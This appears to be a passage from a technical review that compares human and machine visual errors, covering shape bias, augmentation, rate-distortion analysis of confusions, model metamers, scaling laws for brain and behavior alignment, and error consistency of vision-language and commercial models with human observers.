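Comparisons with people also need a fair way to match difficulty. Blur of strength 5 and noise of strength 5 have nothing in common except the number. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore grade distortions by how much they lower human accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, expressed as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The denominator is the standard deviation for undistorted images. Suppose people average about 95% on undistorted images, which is 3 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 75%, or 1.1 in log-odds, has a score of (1.1 − 3) / 0.5 = −3.8.

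The researchers applied this to 65 combinations of distortion and strength, each seen by four people. They used a statistical procedure to sort the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. "OOD" here means unusually difficult for people, whatever the model was trained on. People were only guessing in the extreme-OOD group.

People largely failed on the same near-OOD images and often gave the same wrong answer, probably because the distortion made the object look like something else. With far-OOD images, their errors varied more from person to person, and in the extreme group the agreement mostly disappeared. Agreement depended less on the type of distortion than on its difficulty, although there were exceptions. At low contrast, for example, people still agreed on which far-OOD images were hard but hardly ever gave the same wrong answer.

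This makes an average over all strengths hard to interpret. If people don't agree with each other on an image, no model can agree with all of them. Xu and colleagues therefore leave out the extreme group and divide each model's agreement with people by the human-human ceiling for the same condition. The ranking of model families changed between the near and far groups, and a single score would have hidden that change. But with only four people per condition, the ceilings are uncertain, and dividing by a small, uncertain number can distort the result. The far-OOD group is also the least clearly defined of the four.

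### How long people look

Even one set of images has no single human score. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people on 960 picture questions from ten existing tests for VLMs. In the main experiment, each question had two possible answers. The picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, too short for most eye movements, or for as long as the person wanted. People read the question either before or after seeing the picture. The last column of the table gives the kappa between one person and the majority of the others.

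| Viewing time | Question first appears | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | After the picture | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | Before the picture | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Human accuracy varied by 14 points overall and by up to 24 points on one of the ten tests. Thirteen of the study's 20 models beat people who only glimpsed the picture, but only 6 beat people who knew the question and could take their time. The human-human ceiling also moved, from 0.37 to 0.63, so the same model could look close to human-like in one comparison and far from it in another.

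Most published comparisons leave out this information. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests for vision-language models and found that 52 gave no human score. Only one mentioned a time limit for its participants.

Experiments on object recognition usually report how long people saw each image. Many show it for only 200 or 300 milliseconds, because most networks process an image in a single pass and the researchers wanted to limit people to something similar. Error consistency in these experiments therefore measures whether a model errs like someone who has only glimpsed the image. People with more time might fail on different images, and Kang and colleagues found that different kinds of vision-language model best match people's errors under different viewing conditions.

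For comparisons with vision-language models, one study recommends showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, since this is closest to what a model receives. It cautions that people's scores under these conditions still aren't an upper limit on human ability. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, people scored 60.6% under these conditions, while the original V* study reported 98.95%. The two studies used different answer formats, and the newer one covered only 96 of the questions. It also showed the pictures at a fixed size on the screen, so some details may have been too small to see.

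## Does augmentation make a model's errors more human-like?

Augmentation can make a network rely more on shape, as people do, but its errors still differ from people's. Training on stylized images raised both shape bias and robustness, which suggested that shape bias made networks more robust, but later experiments raised shape bias without improving robustness. Networks trained on distorted images can recognize them better than people can, but they still confuse categories in a different pattern. Adversarial training brought networks somewhat closer to people on a test of whether people can tell apart images that the network can't.

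### Stylized images and the case for shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which renders each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose from 22% to 81%, compared with 96% for people. To check that texture no longer predicted the label, they also trained a network that uses only patches 9 pixels wide. The right label was among its five best guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the stylized version.

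The stylized images also made networks more robust. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized images improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 74.6%, but further training on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%. A network trained only on stylized images lost 16 points of accuracy on clean photographs but still beat the ordinary network on nearly every distortion in the laboratory tests. It did worse on blurred images, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had learned to rely on sharp edges.

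Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues proposed that an observer relying on shape will be robust, because noise, rain and snow easily disrupt an object's texture but leave its outline fairly intact. This would explain both the new network's robustness and people's. But style transfer makes texture useless for predicting the label and also makes the training images much more varied. The added variety is ordinary augmentation, and it could improve robustness whatever features the network uses.

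### Shape bias without robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They turned photographs into edge maps, white lines on a black background that keep an object's shape and remove its texture without adding variety of style. If shape bias causes robustness, training on edge maps should help about as much as training on stylized images.

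The team trained small ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. Each network except the ordinary one trained first on a set of altered images, then on those images together with ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows how they classified 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
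|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it slightly less robust. The most robust network was trained on blended images that kept some natural texture, and only the ordinary network gave fewer shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a byproduct.

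They ranked the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylized photographs. Ranking by the usual ratio reverses that order, because the network trained on stylized photographs gave almost no texture answers. Neither ranking matches the ranking by robustness, so the conclusion holds either way. The test used only 100 images, but they found the same pattern with 200 classes and with several larger networks.

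The edge-map result might partly reflect the training procedure. In the second stage, errors on edge maps counted only 1% as much as errors on photographs, so the network may have lost some of what it had learned from edge maps. However, it kept its shape bias through this stage, so it should also have kept any robustness that depended on shape.

A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks trained on photographs already learn useful shape features but give them little weight. The researchers froze the filters of one such network and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift its internal signals. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. This isn't a practical way to prepare for unknown corruptions, because it requires examples of the corruption.

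Gavrikov and Keuper found similar evidence in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), which compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Neither shape bias nor the spatial frequencies a network relied on could predict how well it generalized overall.

### How cropping and color changes affect shape bias

The low shape bias of ordinary networks also depends heavily on augmentation. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, began by testing whether these networks find shape harder to learn, using figures from psychology in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the architecture does not prevent them from using overall shape.

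Random cropping was one cause of the texture bias. A small crop of a photograph often cuts off most of the object's outline but leaves its texture visible. A ResNet-50 trained with the usual random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% for one trained on the center of each image. Changing the colors, blurring the image or adding noise increased shape bias, and combining these changes increased it further. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

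| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

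The final network preferred shape to texture even though it had never seen a stylized image. It also recognized shapes better, labeling 38.3% of cue-conflict images by shape, up from 11.7%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that networks and people may process images differently mainly because they see different data, rather than because they work differently inside.

The table also supports the view that shape bias and robustness are separate. The first three additions raised accuracy on sketches by 7.4 points. The last three raised shape bias by another 26 points, but they raised accuracy on sketches by less than one point and lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 5. If shape bias made networks good at sketches, accuracy on sketches should have kept rising with it.

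None of these experiments tested whether the networks fail on the same images as people. Ordinary networks mostly don't. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 of them with people and found error consistency close to zero on cue-conflict images and line drawings. The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. In a later comparison of 15 models, seven stood out for high error consistency with people, and neither of the two ResNet-50s trained on stylized images was among them. Those seven were much larger or were trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stylized images.

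### Inferring a rate-distortion curve from mistakes

Caglar and colleagues examined which categories an observer confuses, instead of which cue it prefers. They used rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that asks how much information one must keep to hold errors below a given level. "Distortion" in this theory means the average cost of the errors, not damage to an image, so "error cost" is a clearer name for it here. The method has four steps:

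1. For one observer and one kind and strength of image distortion, count how often images of each category received each answer. With 16 categories, this gives a 16-by-16 table called a confusion matrix.
2. Infer a cost $\rho(x,y)$ for answering $y$ when the image shows $x$. Frequent confusions get low costs and rare ones get high costs.
3. Multiply all the costs by a number $\lambda$ and calculate how an ideal observer with those costs would answer. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the answers hardly depend on the image. When it is large, the observer almost never makes a costly mistake.
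4. For each $\lambda$, calculate the information $R$ that the answers carry about the images, in bits, and the average error cost $D$. The points $(D, R)$ form the curve.

The ideal observer in steps 2 and 3 gives each answer with probability

$$q_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\rho(x,y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is how often it gives answer $y$ overall. In step 2, the procedure searches for the costs that make this formula reproduce the observed table, with a penalty that discourages implausible costs.

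Suppose the only categories are cats and dogs, which are equally common, and confusing them counts as an error of 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the observer guesses, so $R$ is 0 bits and $D$ is 0.5. With $\lambda = 2$, it is right 88% of the time, $R$ is 0.47 and $D$ is 0.12. With $\lambda = 4$, it is right 98% of the time, $R$ is 0.87 and $D$ is 0.02. The slope of the curve is about −1.2 between the first two points and about −3.9 between the last two, so removing the last few errors takes much more information per error than removing the first ones.

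Caglar and colleagues summarize each curve with three numbers:

- **Slope** ($\beta$) is the median slope along the curve. A steeper curve means that the observer needs more information for the same reduction in error cost.
- **Curvature** ($\kappa$) is the variance of the slopes, about 1.8 for the two slopes in the example. They interpret low curvature as graceful decline and high curvature as abrupt collapse.
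- **Area** under the curve (AUC) measures how much information the observer keeps over the whole range of error costs. They treat it as a measure of efficiency.

### Training on distorted images moves the curve

The data came from published experiments that tested people and networks on twelve families of image distortion. The networks included those that Geirhos and colleagues retrained on distorted images in 2018. The table compares three ordinary networks and three groups of retrained ResNet-50s with people under matched conditions. A slope or curvature ratio of 1 would mean an exact match with people on that measure.

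| Network | Accuracy minus human accuracy (points) | Slope relative to people | Curvature relative to people | Area minus human area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.0 | 1.99 | 2.14 | −0.022 |
| ResNet-152 | −1.0 | 1.96 | 2.16 | −0.020 |
| VGG-19 | −1.6 | 1.96 | 2.33 | −0.021 |
| Distortion-trained (20 networks) | −8.0 | 1.54 | 1.79 | −0.026 |
| Trained on one distortion | +12.0 | 1.23 | 0.67 | +0.005 |
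| Trained on a mixture | +17.7 | 1.10 | 0.72 | +0.011 |

The ordinary networks were about as accurate as people, but their slopes and curvatures were around twice as large. The distortion-trained group was closer to people on both measures but less accurate. Networks trained on one distortion or on a mixture were more accurate than people. Their slopes did not differ significantly from people's, but their curvature was about 30% below the human value. The paper's discussion describes curvature after this training as still elevated, which contradicts its results table. No group matched people on all the measures.

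The networks trained on one distortion or a mixture had average slopes close to people's, but their slopes could become especially steep at medium and high levels of uniform noise. People's slopes steepened gradually as the noise grew stronger.

Stylized training did not produce a human-like curve either. In separate experiments, a ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images was about as accurate as people, but its curvature was 1.57 times theirs. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylized and ordinary images had 3.01 times the human curvature. A high shape bias evidently doesn't ensure a human-like pattern of confusions.

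### How much of this is due to training?

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on distorted images. The ordinary networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) have different architectures from the retrained ResNet-50s, and they were trained on all of ImageNet rather than a 16-category subset. Caglar and colleagues also compared the ordinary networks with people under 81 conditions, but the retrained groups under only 33 to 35. A ResNet-50 trained on clean images from the same 16 categories and tested under the same conditions would be a fairer baseline.

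The test images were not equally new to all the networks. In the 2018 experiments, a network trained on one distortion did very well on it but rarely improved on others. The high average accuracy of the "one distortion" group suggests that its results come mostly from distortions the networks had trained on. The 20 distortion-trained networks probably met many unfamiliar distortions, which would explain their lower accuracy. If so, the difference between these groups depends as much on whether the test distortions matched the training ones as on the kind of training.

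Differences in accuracy may account for much of the rest. Among the other models in the study, those with higher accuracy tended to have much lower curvature. Vision transformers, for example, had roughly the same curvature as people overall, but higher curvature once the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The researchers report no such adjustment for the retrained networks, so we don't know whether a network trained on a mixture of distortions would still have lower curvature than people on images where both were equally accurate.

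It is also unclear what curvature means for an observer's behavior. The method calculates a whole curve from the mistakes at a single distortion strength, so it doesn't directly measure how performance declines as images get worse. When Caglar and colleagues checked this, observers with higher curvature lost accuracy more abruptly for noise, blur and similar distortions, but less abruptly for reduced contrast and phase scrambling. Area was a better guide to the decline, with larger areas going with a smoother loss of accuracy. Area was also related to how distinctly a network represents the categories internally, even after adjusting for accuracy.

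### Who gets mistaken for whom

A confusion matrix also shows the direction of mistakes. If an observer labels 10% of dogs as cats but only 4% of cats as dogs, the two rates differ by 6 points. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured these differences for the 120 possible pairs of the 16 categories. Breadth is the share of pairs for which the two rates differ at all. Strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs. They also calculated an overall index,

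$$A = \frac{\|C_0 - C_0^{\top}\|_F}{\|C_0\|_F}$$

where $C_0$ is the table of error rates with the correct answers removed, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The index is 0 if every confusion is equally common in both directions and about 1.41 if every confusion goes only one way.

| Observer | Accuracy | Overall index | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
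| People | 56.4% | 1.04 | 71% | 0.042 |
| Three ordinary networks | 50–52% | 1.32–1.34 | 45–46% | 0.12–0.15 |
| Trained on one distortion | 78.9% | 1.02 | 50% | 0.030 |
| Trained on a mixture | 77.5% | 1.01 | 58% | 0.025 |

People's directional errors were weak and spread over many pairs of categories. Ordinary networks had fewer but much stronger ones, in which they mistook many images of other things for one category but rarely made the reverse mistake. The overused category also changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 gave too many "dog" answers for one kind of warped image, and too many "bottle", "chair" and "clock" answers when only fine detail remained. People's most common wrong answer changed much less between conditions.

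Training on one distortion or a mixture brought the overall index into the human range, but not by making the errors broad and weak like people's. The errors became weak and stayed concentrated on fewer pairs. Caglar and colleagues argue that a single score can therefore make two observers look alike when their mistakes are organized differently. The 20 distortion-trained networks remained more asymmetric than people, with an index of 1.21. (Their accuracy was again about 8 points below people's, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.)

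The result for strength is more convincing than the one for breadth. An observer that makes more errors, or completes more trials, will show at least a tiny difference in more pairs. The networks trained on one distortion or a mixture made about half as many errors as people, which could explain some of their lower breadth. When the researchers reduced the pooled human data to the number of trials that one person completed, breadth dropped to 33%, about the same as for individual people. But every person they analyzed still had weaker directional errors than the ordinary networks.

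In a second data set, networks trained on stylized images had a breadth of 65%, compared with 92% for people, and a strength of 0.055, compared with 0.022. These results have the same problem, because the human data contained about four times as many trials per category, which raises breadth and lowers strength. The overall index, which is less sensitive to the number of trials, was also higher for these networks (1.22 against 0.88). Stylized training therefore doesn't seem to have given networks the human pattern of directional errors, although the size of the remaining difference is uncertain.

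### Images that only the network recognizes

All these comparisons start from images that researchers chose. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather and colleagues, 2023) instead used each network to generate the test images. In color vision research, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural image does.

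To make one, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the activity in the chosen layer matches its activity for, say, a photograph of a dog. The network then labels both images as a dog. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people should also see a dog in the new image. This reverses the usual adversarial example, since a change obvious to people leaves the network's answer the same.

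People could often recognize metamers made from early layers, but those from late layers frequently looked like meaningless patterns to them. Training on stylized images made little difference, so a network can gain a strong shape bias and still treat such patterns as equivalent to photographs. Adversarial training helped considerably more, though people still recognized fewer of the resulting metamers than natural images.

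This is compatible with the handwritten-digit results of Tramèr and colleagues, where adversarial training made networks ignore changes that turned one digit into another, because the two tests measure different failures. Tramèr and colleagues limited how far each pixel could change, whereas metamers can be arbitrarily far from the original photograph. Adversarial training could plausibly make a network classify fewer meaningless patterns as a dog while also making it miss some small changes that matter.

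Adversarial robustness also did not reliably predict how recognizable a network's metamers were to people. Some changes to a network's design made its metamers easier for people to recognize without a matching gain in robustness to attacks. Whether other networks could recognize the metamers was a better predictor. This suggests that much of the mismatch between networks and people comes from individual networks ignoring differences that people and other networks do not ignore.

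## Does more pre-training make a model's errors more human-like?

More pre-training tends to make a model's errors more like people's while the model is less accurate than people. Once the model matches people's accuracy, the agreement between their errors usually levels off, and by some measures it falls. A few commercial models tested in 2026 agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, but only on one small set of silhouettes. Other models with the same accuracy do not agree with people as closely on that set.

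### Where more data helped

The best evidence that more pre-training makes errors more human-like comes from a study that Klein and colleagues later reanalyzed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image. Several people saw the same images, so the study could compare errors image by image. The models had trained on from about 1 million to 940 million images.

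Most models failed on the same sketches as each other, whatever their architecture or training objective, while people failed on different ones. The main exceptions were CLIP and a pair of convolutional networks called SWSL, which trained on 940 million images. Their errors were much closer to people's, and for the first time the team found models that agreed more with people than with standard networks.

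The pattern was similar for silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and cue-conflict images. On these five kinds, people were more robust than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other 12 kinds, which included noise, low contrast and rotation, the best models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models did not have higher error consistency with people.

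The choice of training images can affect a model's mistakes more than its architecture does. Geirhos and colleagues report that two copies of one network, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, agreed less with each other than did two different networks both trained on ImageNet. But a larger dataset was not enough to make errors human-like. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, beat people by a large margin in average accuracy but had low error consistency with them. CLIP, trained on a similar number, 400 million, came fairly close to people on both measures.

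The two models also learned from different labels. Noisy Student used labels guessed by another network, and CLIP used captions from the web. To test whether CLIP just had better labels, the team relabeled ImageNet's 1.3 million images with CLIP's own answers and trained a ResNet-50 on them, but it was no more robust than an ordinary one. CLIP's training objective wasn't enough either, since a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network did badly on the altered images.

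### ViT-22B and Imagen

Later models narrowed the gap a little further. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion images. Imagen generates pictures from written descriptions, but Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used it as a classifier. They added noise to a test image, had Imagen reconstruct it from the description "A bad photo of a dog", and repeated this for every other category. The category whose reconstruction came closest to the test image counted as the answer. The table gives averages over the same 17 kinds of image.

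| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Large vision transformer, 14 million images | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, one caption per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, 4 billion images | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion, another image generator | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
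| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

These figures provide little evidence that scale alone makes a model's errors more human-like. The transformer trained on 14 million images was 17 points more accurate than ResNet-50 but agreed with people no better. ViT-22B trained on about 3,000 times as many images as ResNet-50, but its error consistency was only 0.05 higher. Imagen is smaller than ViT-22B and trained on less data, yet it had the highest score. Learning to generate images may therefore matter more than scale, although people agreed with each other substantially more than with Imagen. The differences among the last five rows are small, and Klein and colleagues found wide confidence intervals for comparisons like these.

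Part of Imagen's advantage could come from the noise in its training. Jaini and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, which raised its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24 and its shape bias to 57%. Adding the noise to the test images as well raised the shape bias to 78% but lowered error consistency to 0.18, so a stronger shape bias again did not ensure more human-like errors.

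*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about scale. A model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect.

### Scaling curves for behavior and for the brain

All these models differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 models from scratch, mainly on subsets of ImageNet and of EcoSet, a collection of about 1.5 million photographs. Their behavioral score measures how closely a model's confusions on 240 images match those of primate observers. Their neural score measures how well the model's internal activity predicts recordings from the visual cortex. They fitted a curve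 to each:

$$S_{\text{behavior}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of training computation, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, and 1 is the best possible score. Neural agreement levels off at 0.48. Behavioral agreement keeps rising toward 1, but so slowly that, by the first formula, halving the remaining distance takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

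More data helped more than larger models did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that ten times as much computation gives the best overall agreement when it goes to about five times as many training examples and a model twice as large. The kind of image mattered too. Training on photographs of places gave less agreement than the curve predicted for objects, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

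This is the clearest evidence that scale itself makes behavior more human-like, but it comes from training sets much smaller than CLIP's, and the researchers caution that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested. The behavioral score also closely tracked accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from more human-like mistakes rather than fewer mistakes.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) later extended the neural half of this work to eight sets of recordings, made with electrodes in monkeys and with fMRI, EEG and MEG in people. Agreement between models and recordings leveled off in all eight. CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 reached similar levels despite large differences in size and training data. Behavioral agreement could still keep rising, since a model could come to share more of people's errors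 without predicting brain activity any better.

### Agreement that falls as accuracy rises

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report a reversal rather than a plateau. They compared models' accuracy on ImageNet with three kinds of agreement. Two involve the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognizing objects.

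| What the models had to match | Where agreement peaked |
|---|---|
| Responses of inferotemporal neurons, from the Brain-Score ranking | At about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best models explained about half of the variation |
| Responses of inferotemporal neurons as monkeys looked at different parts of a picture | At TResNet, a version of ResNet redesigned to run faster |
| The parts of a picture that ClickMe players marked as informative | At an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with wider layers, which captured about half of the variation |

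Past these points, the more accurate models agreed less. EVA-02, which beat people on a relabeled version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network. The maps for some accurate transformers highlighted watermarks and backgrounds that people considered unimportant.

Linsley and colleagues also found that, among the less accurate models, those with larger training sets predicted the second set of neurons better. Among the more accurate models, neither training data, number of parameters, nor architecture explained the differences in how well they predicted those neurons, so more data seems to have helped only up to a point.

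The reversal is less certain than the plateau because the trend lines follow the best-matching models at each level of accuracy, not the average model, and because the researchers located the turning points in the same data. Gokce and colleagues tested many accurate models from the public library used for most of this comparison, and found that the models' agreement with the brain followed the leveling-off curves. It is probably still unclear whether neural agreement falls or merely stops rising.

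The adversarially trained network's position is surprising given how such networks do on other tests. In the 2021 comparison, stronger adversarial training brought a network's shape bias closer to people's but made it less robust to random distortions, and rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Gokce and Schrimpf found that brief adversarial training improved agreement, but only along the curve they had already fitted to other models. A network can evidently use the same parts of a clear photograph as people do and still respond very differently from them when the photograph is distorted or rotated.

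### Decision-variable correlation

Error consistency depends partly on accuracy. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tried to remove this dependence by comparing what lies behind the answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Take two categories, such as boats and cars, and find the direction in an observer's internal activity that best separates them.
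2. Give each image a number for its position along that direction. An image near the middle is one that the observer could easily get wrong.
3. For images of one category, correlate these numbers between two observers. Repeat this for every category and pair, then take the average.

Noisy recordings would make any two observers look less alike, so the researchers divide the correlation by a measure of how consistent each observer is. They measure consistency by splitting each observer's neurons into two halves and correlating the halves. If two observers correlate at 0.4 and each observer's halves correlate at 0.8, the corrected value is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

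They applied the method to recordings from two macaque monkeys that had looked at 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The recordings covered about 100 neurons per animal, from the inferotemporal cortex and from V4, an earlier visual area.

| Compared with the monkeys | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 models with ordinary ImageNet training | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained models | 0.27 |
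| 13 models trained on larger datasets, including CLIP and Noisy Student | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ordinary models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). Adversarial training made models much more like each other (average similarity 0.69), but neither it nor larger datasets made them more like the monkeys.

This counts against the idea that pre-training makes a model's vision more like a primate's. But the differences between the groups of models are about as large as the differences within each group, and two monkeys are a small sample. The monkeys also only looked at the pictures and did not classify them. Qian and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds for people.

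### How agreement changes during training

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one open CLIP model through training, testing saved copies from its random starting point to its 65th pass through the data. They measured how well the model's internal response to a distortion matched people's ratings of image quality. The match peaked in the first few passes and then declined. Over the same period, the model became more accurate, less biased toward texture and more robust to noise.

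Here CLIP's shape bias became more human-like during training, while its judgments of image quality became less so. The researchers think that CLIP first learns fine visual detail, which matters for judging image quality, and later learns more abstract features. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of correlations between measures that all changed over the same training run of one model. Also, quality ratings measure how bad a distortion looks, not whether someone can still recognize the object.

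There is a parallel in language. Reading slows down at unexpected words, and a language model gives a measure of how unexpected each word is, its surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that larger models predicted the next word better but reading times worse. For example, the larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models have memorized sequences that most readers have not.

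In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) disputed the claim that larger models are less human-like. When they took predictions from a model's intermediate layers instead of its last one, larger models fitted human reading data at least as well as smaller ones. Larger models may therefore form human-like predictions internally that their final output no longer reflects. Reading times are not errors, but the result shows how much a comparison with people can depend on which part of a model one examines.

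### Rankings that change with difficulty

In a recent study of model errors, Xu and colleagues found that VLMs and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on moderately difficult (near-OOD) images. On very difficult (far-OOD) images, VLMs and vision transformers agreed with people more than convolutional networks did. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero under strong blur and strong uniform noise.

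The VLMs, which were versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, agreed with people most consistently. This fits the 2021 result for CLIP and may reflect their pre-training on captions, but Xu and colleagues say their study can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The models did better on a narrower measure, how often two observers who both get an image wrong give the same wrong answer. On moderately difficult images, several models came close to the rate between people.

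### Frontier models on silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. The commercial models answered in words. For models that only turn images into numbers, the researchers used another 80 silhouettes to work out how each model represents each category. The table shows some of the results, and its first row gives the average agreement between two people.

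| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| SigLIP, a relative of CLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 76.2% | 0.22 |

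Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four, all commercial, reached the level of error consistency found between people. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with a model's error consistency with people (rank correlation 0.38). GPT-5.5 and the vision transformer had the same accuracy, but the transformer's error consistency was less than half as high. Newer models did not always agree more with people, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.6.

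The count of four could easily have been different. GPT-5.4 Pro cleared the ceiling by only 0.004, and several models, including two Gemini models, fell just short of it. Agreement between individual people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a ceiling based on ten people is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human value, and Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people. They can't attribute this parity to scale because the companies don't disclose the models' sizes.

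The result for silhouettes did not extend to the study's other tasks. In an odd-one-out test with photographs of objects, the best model, GPT-5.5, matched the most common human choice 56% of the time, while people's choices were 86% consistent when researchers repeated the test. CLIP did best among the models that only turn images into numbers, but it was unremarkable at picking out the least similar color. DINOv2, which had trained without captions, did best of these models on that task. This is further evidence that the training objective matters as well as the amount of data.

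### Models that answer questions about pictures

In HumanVQA, Kang and colleagues found an error consistency of about 0.4 for the best combinations of model and viewing condition, well below the 0.63 for people who knew the question and had unlimited time. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while people under those conditions averaged 81.0%.

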